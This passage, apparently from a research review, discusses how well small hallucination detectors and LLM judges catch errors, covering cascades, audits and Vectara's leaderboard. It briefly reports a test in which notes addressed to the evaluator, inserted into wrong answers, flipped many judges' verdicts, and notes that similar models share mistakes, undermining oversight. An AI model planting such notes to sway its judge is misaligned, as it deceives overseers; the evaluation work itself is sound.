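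HHEM passed nearly every summary, so its balanced accuracy was near 50% even though it wasn't guessing. Its balanced accuracy and macro-F1, together with the number of summaries in each class, imply a recall of about 8% and a specificity of about 97%. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into claims and checked each one, HHEM's balanced accuracy rose to 66.7%, with an implied recall of about 60% and specificity of about 73%. HHEM could apparently detect many of the errors, but missed them among sound statements when it scored the whole summary. The comparison slightly favors claim-by-claim checking, since Bao and colleagues chose the articles using verdicts on whole summaries.

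### Detectors trained on different errors

A detector learns whatever distinguishes the hallucinated examples in its training data, which may have little to do with hallucination. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that use a language model's internal activity, including ReDeEP, which measures how much the model draws on the source and how much on its own stored knowledge. For answers from Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.73 on RAGTruth as a whole, but within the dataset's three tasks its AUC was only 0.64 for answering questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for turning structured data into prose.

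The overall figure was higher because the tasks differ in how often the generator hallucinates. People had labelled 86% of the answers based on structured data as hallucinated, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a rule that flagged every answer based on structured data and passed all the others had an AUC of 0.71, almost as good as ReDeEP's. The structured data appears in a distinctive computer format, and a simple classifier could recognise these tasks perfectly from the model's activations. A detector trained on all three tasks can therefore appear to detect hallucinations when it mostly detects the format.

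The researchers then took five methods they had trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. The AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, which is no better than guessing or barely better. A simple classifier that had reached 0.80 on RAGTruth fell to 0.51. Transfer from one RAGTruth task to another was also mostly poor.

These methods depend on activations, so the results may not apply to detectors that use only text. MiniCheck's steady scores on three of Tamber and colleagues' four collections show that a text-based detector can handle some change. But if most of the errors in its training data are swapped names, as in the Osiris example about the orchestra, it gets little training in detecting a missing "may".

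Detectors can also become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges on answers from models newer or older than those that produced their training data. Most judges had difficulty with the newer models' answers, but the older models' answers caused relatively little trouble. All the judges lost some accuracy on questions missing from their training data. A company that upgrades its generator but keeps the same detector may therefore lose recall without any visible sign, especially if the new model's remaining errors are subtler.

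### Errors that a generator repeats

Without a source to check against, a detector has to supply the facts itself. In *Variation in Verification*, detectors often solved the problem themselves and compared the generator's answer with their own. This causes false alarms when the detector's solution is wrong. On the hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms involved a mistake in its own solution. A detector can also miss errors, because a detector with no information about an obscure person has no reason to reject a plausible but wrong date of birth.

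One common workaround is to ask the generator the same question several times. If its answers vary, it was probably guessing. This check requires no outside knowledge but fails when the generator gives the same wrong answer every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same thing as the first. They treated two answers as equivalent if an entailment model found that each supported the other. Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much less common as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the errors that remained.

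Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector separately on the two kinds of error. The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to science questions. The last row adds their own method.

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning across repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
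| Asking the generator whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on the generator's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Every method did worse on self-consistent errors. The method based on variation did worst, as expected, since these errors are defined by a lack of variation. The classifier's decline suggests that even inside the generator, a self-consistent error looks more like a correct answer than a guess does.

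The researchers' improvement, a cross-model probe, gives the question and the generator's answer to a second model, which they call the verifier. A separate classifier scores the verifier's activations, and the program combines the two scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × generator's score + λ × verifier's score

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers chose the value that worked best on a validation set. The second model needs to process the answer only once, so the method takes much less compute than sampling more answers.

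The verifier can be smaller than the generator. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier on the generator's own activations had an AUC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding activations from Llama-3.2-3B raised this to 0.845, from Qwen2.5-3B to 0.836, and from Llama-3.1-70B to 0.879. The largest verifier helped most, and the 3B verifier from a different family helped slightly more than the one from the generator's family. But the method needs activations from both models, so a company that rents its generator could use only the verifier's. With Llama-3.2-3B, those alone gave an AUC of 0.813, slightly below the result from the generator's own activations.

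### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The cross-model probe works because a second model may not share the generator's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. However, it isn't clear how much overlap to expect by chance. If Llama-3.1-70B were consistently wrong on 10% of all questions, and its errors were unrelated to Qwen2.5-14B's, it would be wrong on about 10% of these questions and give the same wrong answer on fewer. An overlap of 9.6% could therefore be small in absolute terms but still well above chance.

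Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for this. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A simple measure of similarity removes this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

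If the two models' results matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, has the same form but also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer option. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. By this measure, popular models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, using only their own knowledge, and the effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score was 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the effect was generally larger for small judges. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice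 version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge ranked the less accurate model higher.

The two studies are compatible because most of a model's specific mistakes may still be unique to it, even though the overlap between models is larger than chance and growing. A detector that is less capable than the generator may make somewhat different mistakes, but it also has less knowledge and is more easily influenced by an answer like its own. Choosing a detector from another model family seems sensible, though Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit can be small. It also won't help with mistakes that both models learned from the same widely repeated misconception.

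### What a detector can learn from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a detector that sees only correct examples usually cannot succeed, however powerful it is. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

1. There is a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, and each world is a set of true statements. The detector can check whether a statement is true in any given world, but it does not know which world is the real one.
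2. The detector sees true statements from the real world one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually.
3. The detector can ask whether the generator is able to produce any particular statement.
4. After each new example, the detector guesses whether the generator ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct.

A detector can always succeed under these conditions only if some method could also identify which possible world is the real one from true statements alone. Earlier work by the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that this is possible for very few collections of worlds.

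Suppose there is an endless list of numbered statements, and the generator can produce all of them. In one possible world, every statement is true, so the generator never hallucinates. In each of the others, the true statements stop at some number. After receiving statements 1 to 100, the detector can't distinguish a false statement 101 from a true one that hasn't appeared yet. If it always waits for more examples, it will be wrong in the world where the true statements stop at 100. If it eventually concludes that they have stopped, statement 101 may then appear and prove it wrong, and the same thing can happen at every later number.

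Labelled errors remove the problem. If the detector sees every possible statement, each correctly labelled true or false, it only has to wait for a false statement that the generator can produce. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this strategy eventually gives the right answer for every such collection of worlds. They take this as support for training detectors on expert-labelled errors.

The theorem concerns only whether a generator ever hallucinates, which is narrower than its title suggests. It does not address whether a particular answer is wrong or how often errors occur. The detector has no source to compare an answer with, so the theorem does not show that checking a summary against a document must fail. The theorem also puts no limit on the detector's computing power, so the negative result applies equally to strong and weak detectors.

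The positive result is just as idealised, because it requires that every false statement eventually gets a correct label. Real detectors have far fewer labels. For example, RAGTruth's roughly 18,000 labelled answers all come from six models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B generation.

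## When is a small detector good enough?

A small detector can do about as well as a much larger judge when it has the source and can find the error by comparing the model's output directly with it. It does much worse without the source, or when judging the output requires a calculation, a proof or expert knowledge. The detector's size also matters, but usually less than these conditions.

### How much does size matter?

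Tamber and colleagues tested detectors ranging in size from a 110-million-parameter model to GPT-4o on the same four collections of human-labelled summaries. The table shows average balanced accuracy for eight of them, first on whole summaries and then on separate claims. The researchers gave the general models one prompt for summaries and another for claims.

| Detector | Parameters | Whole summaries | Separate claims |
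|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck, small version | 355 million | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| MiniCheck, large version | 7 billion | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 58.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 77.4% | 73.0% |

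The larger general models did better. On whole summaries, Qwen2.5 gained about 10 points between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and Llama gained 15 between 8 billion and 70 billion, although the larger Llama is also a later version. Specialised training can make up for much of the disadvantage of a smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck beat the Qwen model of the same size by 8 points and came within 4 points of GPT-4o. Leaving out FaithBench, which selected articles on which detectors disagreed, narrows the gap with GPT-4o to 3 points.

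The eight detectors' scores span 19 points when they judge whole summaries but only 8 when they judge separate claims. On claims, HHEM-2.1-Open scores 6 points below GPT-4o. However, Tamber and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to split the summaries into claims, so the small detectors still relied on a large model.

Matching GPT-4o is also a modest standard. If a generator hallucinates in 10% of its answers, a detector with 77% recall and 77% specificity would flag 28% of all its answers.

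*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested size more directly by using four versions of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks asked which of two answers was better, not whether an answer was hallucinated. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest model was right 46% of the time, no better than chance, and the 4-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a smaller gain on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. After correction for the number of tests, these were the only significant gains between neighbouring sizes.

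Size may still matter above 4 billion parameters, because Yang and colleagues tested only neighbouring sizes against each other, and several small gains could add up to a real one. On LLMBar, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 68%, but on the other two datasets the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest. One of these two is the closest to checking a single answer, because the judge graded each answer to a technical question on a three-level scale. Agreement with the human grades fell from 59.5% for the smallest model to 53% for the largest, but with only 200 answers this may be chance.

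Very small judges may do poorly partly because they are bad at following instructions and stating a verdict. Singh and colleagues' classifiers, which use a model's activations rather than its stated verdict, worked almost as well with a 0.5-billion-parameter model as with a 9-billion-parameter one.

Asking a small judge several times doesn't make up for its size. On LLMBar, a majority vote of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 raised accuracy only from 46% to 48%, because the model usually repeated its mistakes.

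Letting a small detector reason before it answers can make it much more accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult question, a 4-billion-parameter decision model called Kev-4B scored 67%. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of the same size, scored 66% when it answered immediately and 84% after reasoning for up to 4,000 tokens, which matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But with reasoning, each verdict took about two minutes on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B, and that delay removes much of the benefit of using a small model.

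### What the detector needs to see

A missing source limits large judges as well as small ones. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system retrieved three passages but replied that they gave no basis for an estimate. A judge given only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong, which is understandable because a careful system should admit when it lacks information. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500. When given the passages, the judge cited these figures and flagged the answer.

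Kumar and colleagues tested how much access to the source helps a judge, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. Each model judged 1,100 human-labelled claims with and without the source. Balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without it and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by about 19 points, while the choice of judge made a difference of only about 2 points within each condition. With only three judges tested, a much more knowledgeable model might still do better without the source.

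The detector may not need the whole source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source, and its false alarms rose slightly. This approach should suit small detectors that can't process long documents at once, if the search finds the right sentences. When the researchers gave the judge the source for a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per sound answer, compared with 12.4 with no source.

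For some tasks, a small detector can check a response against a correct answer written in advance instead of the source. In one of Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer to each question, and the decision models checked whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 models then scored 90% to 93% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and Kev-4B rose from 67% to 88%. The method saves the most money when many responses share a reference. Using Jev, another of the decision models, to choose among 16 responses this way cost about a sixteenth as much as using GPT-5.6 with reasoning. A company that checks one answer per question would save less, since it would still have to pay the strong model to answer every question.

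References work less well when many answers are acceptable. On short questions with one right answer, Kumar and colleagues' judge had a balanced accuracy of 92% with a reference and 85% with the source. But on news summaries, giving the judge a correct human-written summary along with the article lowered its balanced accuracy from 77% to 62%. The judge apparently flagged true statements because the human-written summary left them out.

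Giving a small detector human annotations of similar answers can help more than switching to a larger model. FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, shows a judge model nine other summaries of the same article, with people's annotations of their errors. On FaithBench, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's balanced accuracy from 53% to 72%, while Qwen2.5-72B reached only 58% without the annotations. The method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so it suits a fixed test better than live traffic.

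A detector that lacks the source can also make answers worse if the generator revises them using its feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a small generator revise its answers to factual questions. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73% when the feedback came from a judge that was given the question but not the source. Simply telling the generator to revise lowered accuracy almost as much, to 74%, so the judge's feedback added nothing useful. When the judge had the source, feedback from Gemini raised accuracy by about 1 point and feedback from Claude Haiku raised it by 16.

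#### Can an entailment model do the job?

When the source is available, the detector doesn't have to be a general language model. Kumar and colleagues built a detector from DeBERTa-v3-large, a small entailment model of the kind HallDetect uses. Their program links each claim to the source sentences that support or contradict it, then looks for patterns such as a claim with no support. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than Gemini did.

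This result is less impressive given the false complaints, which averaged 7.5 per sound answer for Gemini and 5.6 for the entailment detector. A developer who blocked every answer with a complaint would probably block most of the sound ones. Gemini's total combines complaints from three passes, which raises both its recall and its false alarms.

The entailment detector failed on summaries from HaluEval, whose hallucinated versions were written by ChatGPT. It flagged 96% of the hallucinated summaries but also 92% of the sound ones, a balanced accuracy of 52.2%. Summaries reword their sources, and the detector tended to mark reworded text as unsupported. MiniCheck handles such text better, and its training data included facts spread over several sentences. On the collections used to test MiniCheck, the entailment detector had a balanced accuracy of 62%, compared with the 75% reported in the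 MiniCheck paper. However, Kumar and colleagues used only a sample of the claims.

### Reading a verdict off the text or working it out

Some verdicts require more work than others, even with the same kind of input. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compares Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, with sixteen other judges. TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's size, so "weaker" here means that Jev does worse on difficult tasks. Jev costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, which is 0.36% of the $12.18 charged for the main comparison model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

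| Task | Jev's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether supplied evidence supports an answer | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Choosing the better of two ordinary answers | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Choosing the correct answer to a difficult question | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| The same, for logic puzzles only | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Choosing the better answer when the worse one is more elaborate | 76.6% | 90.1% |

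The first row, which covers 3,000 answers from HaluEval, is the closest to hallucination detection. Jev's recall was 80.1% and GPT-6's was 79.6%, but Jev raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 94.4% against 97.1%. After a researcher corrected faulty labels in a sample of 240 answers, Jev had ten errors left and GPT-6 had four. Jev's error rate on that sample was only 2.5 percentage points higher, but it was two and a half times GPT-6's.

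Li and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to tasks where the judge has to derive the verdict because the text doesn't show it directly. When a bug was visible in a program's code, both judges picked the correct program at least 99% of the time. Jev trailed by 21 points on programs whose behaviour the judge had to trace, by 14 in mathematics, and by 7 on questions of expert knowledge.

Elaborate writing misled Jev as well. Its accuracy was 85.4% when both answers had the same style, but 76.6% when the worse one was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell by less than 2 points. This matters when judging a production model, because its wrong answers are often well written. Some decision models are also vulnerable to text aimed at the judge. Subramanian edited incorrect responses to include a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed less than 5% of the correct verdicts from five models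 but 17% to 49% of those from the other nine.

The good result on supplied evidence comes almost entirely from short answers, since only 129 of the 3,000 answers were longer than 20 words. On 400 summaries, Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 each agreed with about 70% of the labels. On 200 general responses without a source, they agreed with only 54% to 56% of the labels, although their average confidence was above 90%. Jev matched a stronger judge on these responses, but neither was good enough to use.

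Other tests of decision models also gave mixed results. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a combination of these models beat the general model GPT-6 Sol by 0.6 to 2.6 points of balanced accuracy on three types of hallucination, at 1% to 3% of the cost. On two other types, the combination scored 3.9 and 7.1 points lower than GPT-6 Sol. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), Jev had lower balanced accuracy than both general models on MEMERAG, a multilingual set of answers based on retrieved passages. So a developer can't assume that a detector that does well on short English answers will do well on other material.

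### Passing uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

A developer can use the weaker judge for easy cases and pay for a stronger one only when necessary. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this arrangement, called a cascade.

1. Jev judges every item and returns a probability for each possible verdict. The highest of these is its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, Jev's verdict is final.
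3. If not, GPT-6 judges the item without seeing Jev's verdict, and GPT-6's verdict is final.

The cost per item is Jev's fee, plus GPT-6's fee multiplied by the share of items the cascade escalates. The table shows results with a threshold of 0.9. RewardBench contains mostly ordinary pairs of answers. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the cascade averaged the probabilities.

| Test | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
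|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88.4% | 88.2% | 17% | 20% |
| RewardBench | 92.5% | 93.8% | 25% | 26% |
| JudgeBench | 93.1% | 92.3% | 65% | 66% |

The cascade retained at least 99% of GPT-6's accuracy on each test. It beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges made different mistakes and Jev's confidence was usually low when it was wrong. On JudgeBench, Jev's confidence was low so often that the cascade saved only a third of the cost.

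The right threshold depends on the task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, the cascade could accept all of Jev's verdicts on RewardBench, but had to escalate 11% of items on HaluEval and 90% on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with about 100 labelled items from the actual workload. The developer runs both judges on these items and simulates the cascade at each possible threshold. An item scores 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. If d is the mean score, s its standard deviation and n the number of items, the developer chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition:

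d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

The condition allows for sampling error and makes it unlikely that the cascade loses more than 2 percentage points of accuracy. In simulations, the loss exceeded 2 points about 5% of the time under this condition with 96 or more labels, compared with 40% to 50% of the time under a rule that used only the mean.

Li and colleagues then tested the procedure live on 570 new pairs of answers to difficult questions. Jev alone was right on 76.1% of them and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6 alone. When the first judge is poor at a task, a well-chosen threshold protects accuracy mainly by sending most cases to the second judge.

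The first judge's confidence also has to indicate when its verdict might be wrong, and weaker judges' confidence tends to be a less reliable guide. In Subramanian's tests, confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.90 for two of the stronger decision models, including Jev, and 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B.

### Auditing the accepted answers

The detector may accept a subtly wrong answer with high confidence, in which case the answer never reaches the stronger judge.

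Without the program that links claims to evidence, Kumar and colleagues' entailment model gave claims containing a hallucination a median support score of 0.986, compared with 0.995 for sound claims. A cascade that accepted every claim scoring above 0.9 would therefore let through at least half of the hallucinated ones. Jev's confidence is more reliable, but it too becomes less reliable on misleading text. When its confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was wrong on 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was. On the general responses without a source, its confidence did not predict whether it was right.

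Suppose a generator writes 10,000 answers, 300 of them hallucinated. A detector accepts 8,500 with high confidence, including 85 hallucinated ones, and escalates the other 1,500 to a judge that never makes a mistake. The cascade catches 215 of the 300 hallucinated answers, a recall of 72%. A developer who reviewed only the escalated answers would find every final verdict correct and see no sign of the 85 misses.

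A random audit would expose them. The developer draws a sample from the accepted answers, regardless of confidence, and has people compare each answer with its source. In the example, 1% of accepted answers are hallucinated, so an audit of 300 would find three on average. The chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An audit of this size is therefore likely to reveal that errors are getting through, but only roughly how many. Three errors in 300 answers are compatible with a rate from 0.3% to 2.9%, or about 30 to 250 hallucinations among the 8,500 accepted answers.

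A developer who reviewed only the least confident accepted answers, or only those that users complain about, would miss the errors that look most convincing. The developer can still sample some groups more heavily, such as long summaries, as long as every accepted answer has a known chance of being selected and the calculation corrects for the unequal chances.

Having a stronger model do the audit would be cheaper, but that model may make the same mistakes. In Li and colleagues' tests, Jev gave 2,332 items a confidence of 1, and about 50 of those verdicts didn't match the labels. GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332, so an audit by GPT-6 would have found almost none of these errors. Some of the labels were probably faulty, but the audit couldn't have shown which.

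Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem when judges graded essays, dialogue and other text against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three inexpensive LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it 95% of the time. Human raters had disagreed with one another about most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible judgments.

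People are therefore the safer auditors, though they also miss errors, as the relabelling of RAGTruth showed. They need the full source and enough time to check each claim, and they should decide before seeing the detector's verdict, which might sway them.

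## What does a hallucination rate measured by a small detector say about a production model?

Perhaps the best-known hallucination rates come from Vectara's public leaderboard, which has compared language models since 2023. Vectara also sells the detector that produces the rankings.

### How the leaderboard produces a rate

Vectara puts every model through the same procedure.

1. The model receives an article and a fixed prompt, which asks for a concise, factual summary no longer than 20% of the article. The prompt also tells the model: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."
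2. If the article is unreadable or says too little, the model may refuse with a set sentence. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, but the leaderboard also lists each model's answer rate, the share of articles it summarised.
3. Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores each summary against its article from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable, since a refusal contains no claims, but it can lower the measured rate of a model that refuses difficult articles. Suppose a model refuses the hardest 5% of articles, and HHEM would have flagged half of its summaries of them. If its measured rate on the other articles is 3.3%, its rate across all articles would have been about 5.6%. Vectara limits the problem by excluding models with an answer rate below 95% from its main chart.

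Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard. The announcement of the current version ends by offering customers both HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and high rates for famous models are good advertising for both. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but HHEM's verdicts are harder for outsiders to check because the articles are private. Keeping the articles private also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

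### Harder articles and higher rates

Vectara's original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Most were short, with a median length of 217 words according to Tamber and colleagues. By August 2025, the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard were between 0.6% and 0.8%. On 1,000 articles, that is the difference between six and eight flagged summaries, which is far too small to rank the models.

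Vectara replaced the articles in November 2025 because the top models' scores had become close. The new set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. One example comes from a technical manual and explains which pins on an electronic device determine how it starts up.

Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini-3-pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. With over 7,000 summaries per model, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 0.8 for Gemini-3-pro, so chance explains little of the difference. HHEM flags Gemini-3-pro about four times as often, but we can't tell why from these rates.

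The rates are also much higher than on the old leaderboard. Vectara attributes the increase to the harder articles, and its results fit that explanation, because HHEM flagged more summaries of complex articles than of simple ones, and more of long articles than of short ones. But long technical articles are also harder for a detector, so some of the increase could be false alarms.

Longer articles also allow longer summaries. Under the 20% rule, the limit is about 43 words for a 217-word article and 2,000 words for a 10,000-word article. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, about 5% of summaries with five claims will contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with 14% of summaries with fifteen. The leaderboard lists each model's average summary length but doesn't adjust the hallucination rate for it.

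Along with the articles, Vectara changed the prompt and replaced HHEM-2.1, the detector that scored the list in August 2025, with HHEM-2.3. An unchanged model could therefore have a much higher hallucination rate on the new leaderboard than on the old one.

### Why do some capable models score worse?

Oddly, a light model had the lowest rate, while several flagship reasoning models had rates three or four times as high. The reasoning models may have added more unsupported material, though much of it may have been true, or HHEM may have raised more false alarms on their summaries.

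The most useful evidence concerns two DeepSeek models. On the old leaderboard, R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for its predecessor V3, which doesn't.

Bao, Xu and Mendelevitch, in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, also scored the two models' summaries with a method from Google that averages the verdicts of three LLM judges. Vectara used GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro as the judges. R1 did worse by this method too, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of HHEM. R1 also produced more borderline cases, which probably makes its rate more sensitive to the cut-off. If Vectara had flagged summaries scoring below 0.4 instead of 0.5, R1 might have lost more of its flags than V3.

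#### True statements that the article doesn't contain

Xu and Mendelevitch conclude in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* that R1 "overhelps" by adding correct facts that are missing from the article. They did not find that reasoning was the main cause of R1's high hallucination rate. The FaithBench annotators labelled this kind of added fact benign.

It is fair to count unsupported statements against R1, since the leaderboard's prompt forbids them. A law firm might also object to them, because nobody can trace them to the source document. But it would be a serious mistake to read 14.3% as the share of R1's summaries that contain something false.

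The same explanation could apply to GPT-5 or Gemini-3-pro. A model with more knowledge has more to add, and HHEM is designed to flag even true statements that the source doesn't support. This is only a guess, because the evidence is about R1.

#### False alarms

A human check of the DeepSeek summaries gives some idea of how many flags were wrong. Vectara reports how often HHEM and three versions of an LLM judge agreed with human annotators.

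| Detector | Agreement on R1's summaries | Agreement on V3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| LLM judge, simple question | 14% | 63% |
| LLM judge, told to reason step by step | 17% | 67% |
| LLM judge, told to go sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |

An agreement of 14% is very low, most likely because people had labelled most of these R1 summaries as hallucinated and the judge passed nearly all of them. The judge may have passed them because the additions were true. But HHEM flagged only 14.3% of R1's summaries in the full test, so a sample of mostly hallucinated summaries was probably not random.

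If the sample consisted of summaries that HHEM had already flagged, HHEM's agreement with the annotators is its precision. HHEM would then have correctly flagged about 12.6% of R1's summaries and 2.7% of V3's, so false alarms would explain very little of the gap between the models. However, HHEM's lead over the LLM judges would mean less, because the sample couldn't include any hallucination that HHEM missed.

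Vectara's announcement doesn't report HHEM's recall or specificity on summaries by the models of late 2025. But HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. This is evidence against the idea that long, complex articles cause false alarms regardless of the summary. False alarms alone could explain Gemini-3-pro's rate only if HHEM wrongly flagged Gemini-3-pro's sound summaries at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's.

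That is possible, because the two models may write differently. HHEM may wrongly flag some reworded text, as Kumar and colleagues' entailment detector does, though clearly far less often. This would penalise a model that paraphrases or draws inferences and favour one that stays close to the original wording. A model could avoid hallucinations altogether by copying parts of the article, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge, and it would then top the leaderboard without being very useful.

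Subtle errors can't explain why capable models score worse. If capable models' errors are harder to detect, HHEM misses more of them, which lowers these models' measured hallucination rates. The true gap between Gemini-3-pro and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite could then be wider than the leaderboard shows.

For R1, the best explanation on current evidence is that the model adds true but unsupported statements. For the other reasoning models, nobody has published the human labels needed to choose between the explanations.

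### Do people rank the models in the same order?

Even if the rates are wrong, the leaderboard could still rank the models correctly. Tamber and colleagues tested this with the ten models that had human-annotated summaries in FaithBench. They counted inversions, meaning pairs of models that two rankings place in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a random order would produce 22.5 inversions on average.

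Vectara's leaderboard, which then used HHEM-2.1-Open, ordered 16 pairs of models differently from the human ranking. That is more than a third of the pairs, only a little better than chance. FaithJudge, the researchers' own method, got six pairs wrong.

The comparison probably makes HHEM look somewhat worse than it is, because FaithBench overrepresents its mistakes. The human ranking also counts benign and questionable additions as hallucinations, and Tamber and colleagues show that the ranking changes depending on which labels are counted. With only 75 summaries per model, each model's rate in the human ranking has a margin of error of around 10 percentage points, so some pairs of models may be too close to rank.

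#### Judging with annotated examples

FaithJudge gets closer to the human ranking. It gives a judge model, usually OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort, other models' annotated summaries of the same article. Annotators mark each suspect phrase in these summaries, identify the relevant part of the article and give the phrase one of the FaithBench labels.

If an annotator has marked "No birds can fly" as a distortion of "Penguins cannot fly", the judge can check for that mistake in the next summary of the same article. This helps because different models often make errors on the same part of an article. Adding more annotated summaries to the prompt raised recall noticeably and lowered specificity slightly.

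Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on 750 FaithBench summaries. The table compares its verdicts with the human labels.

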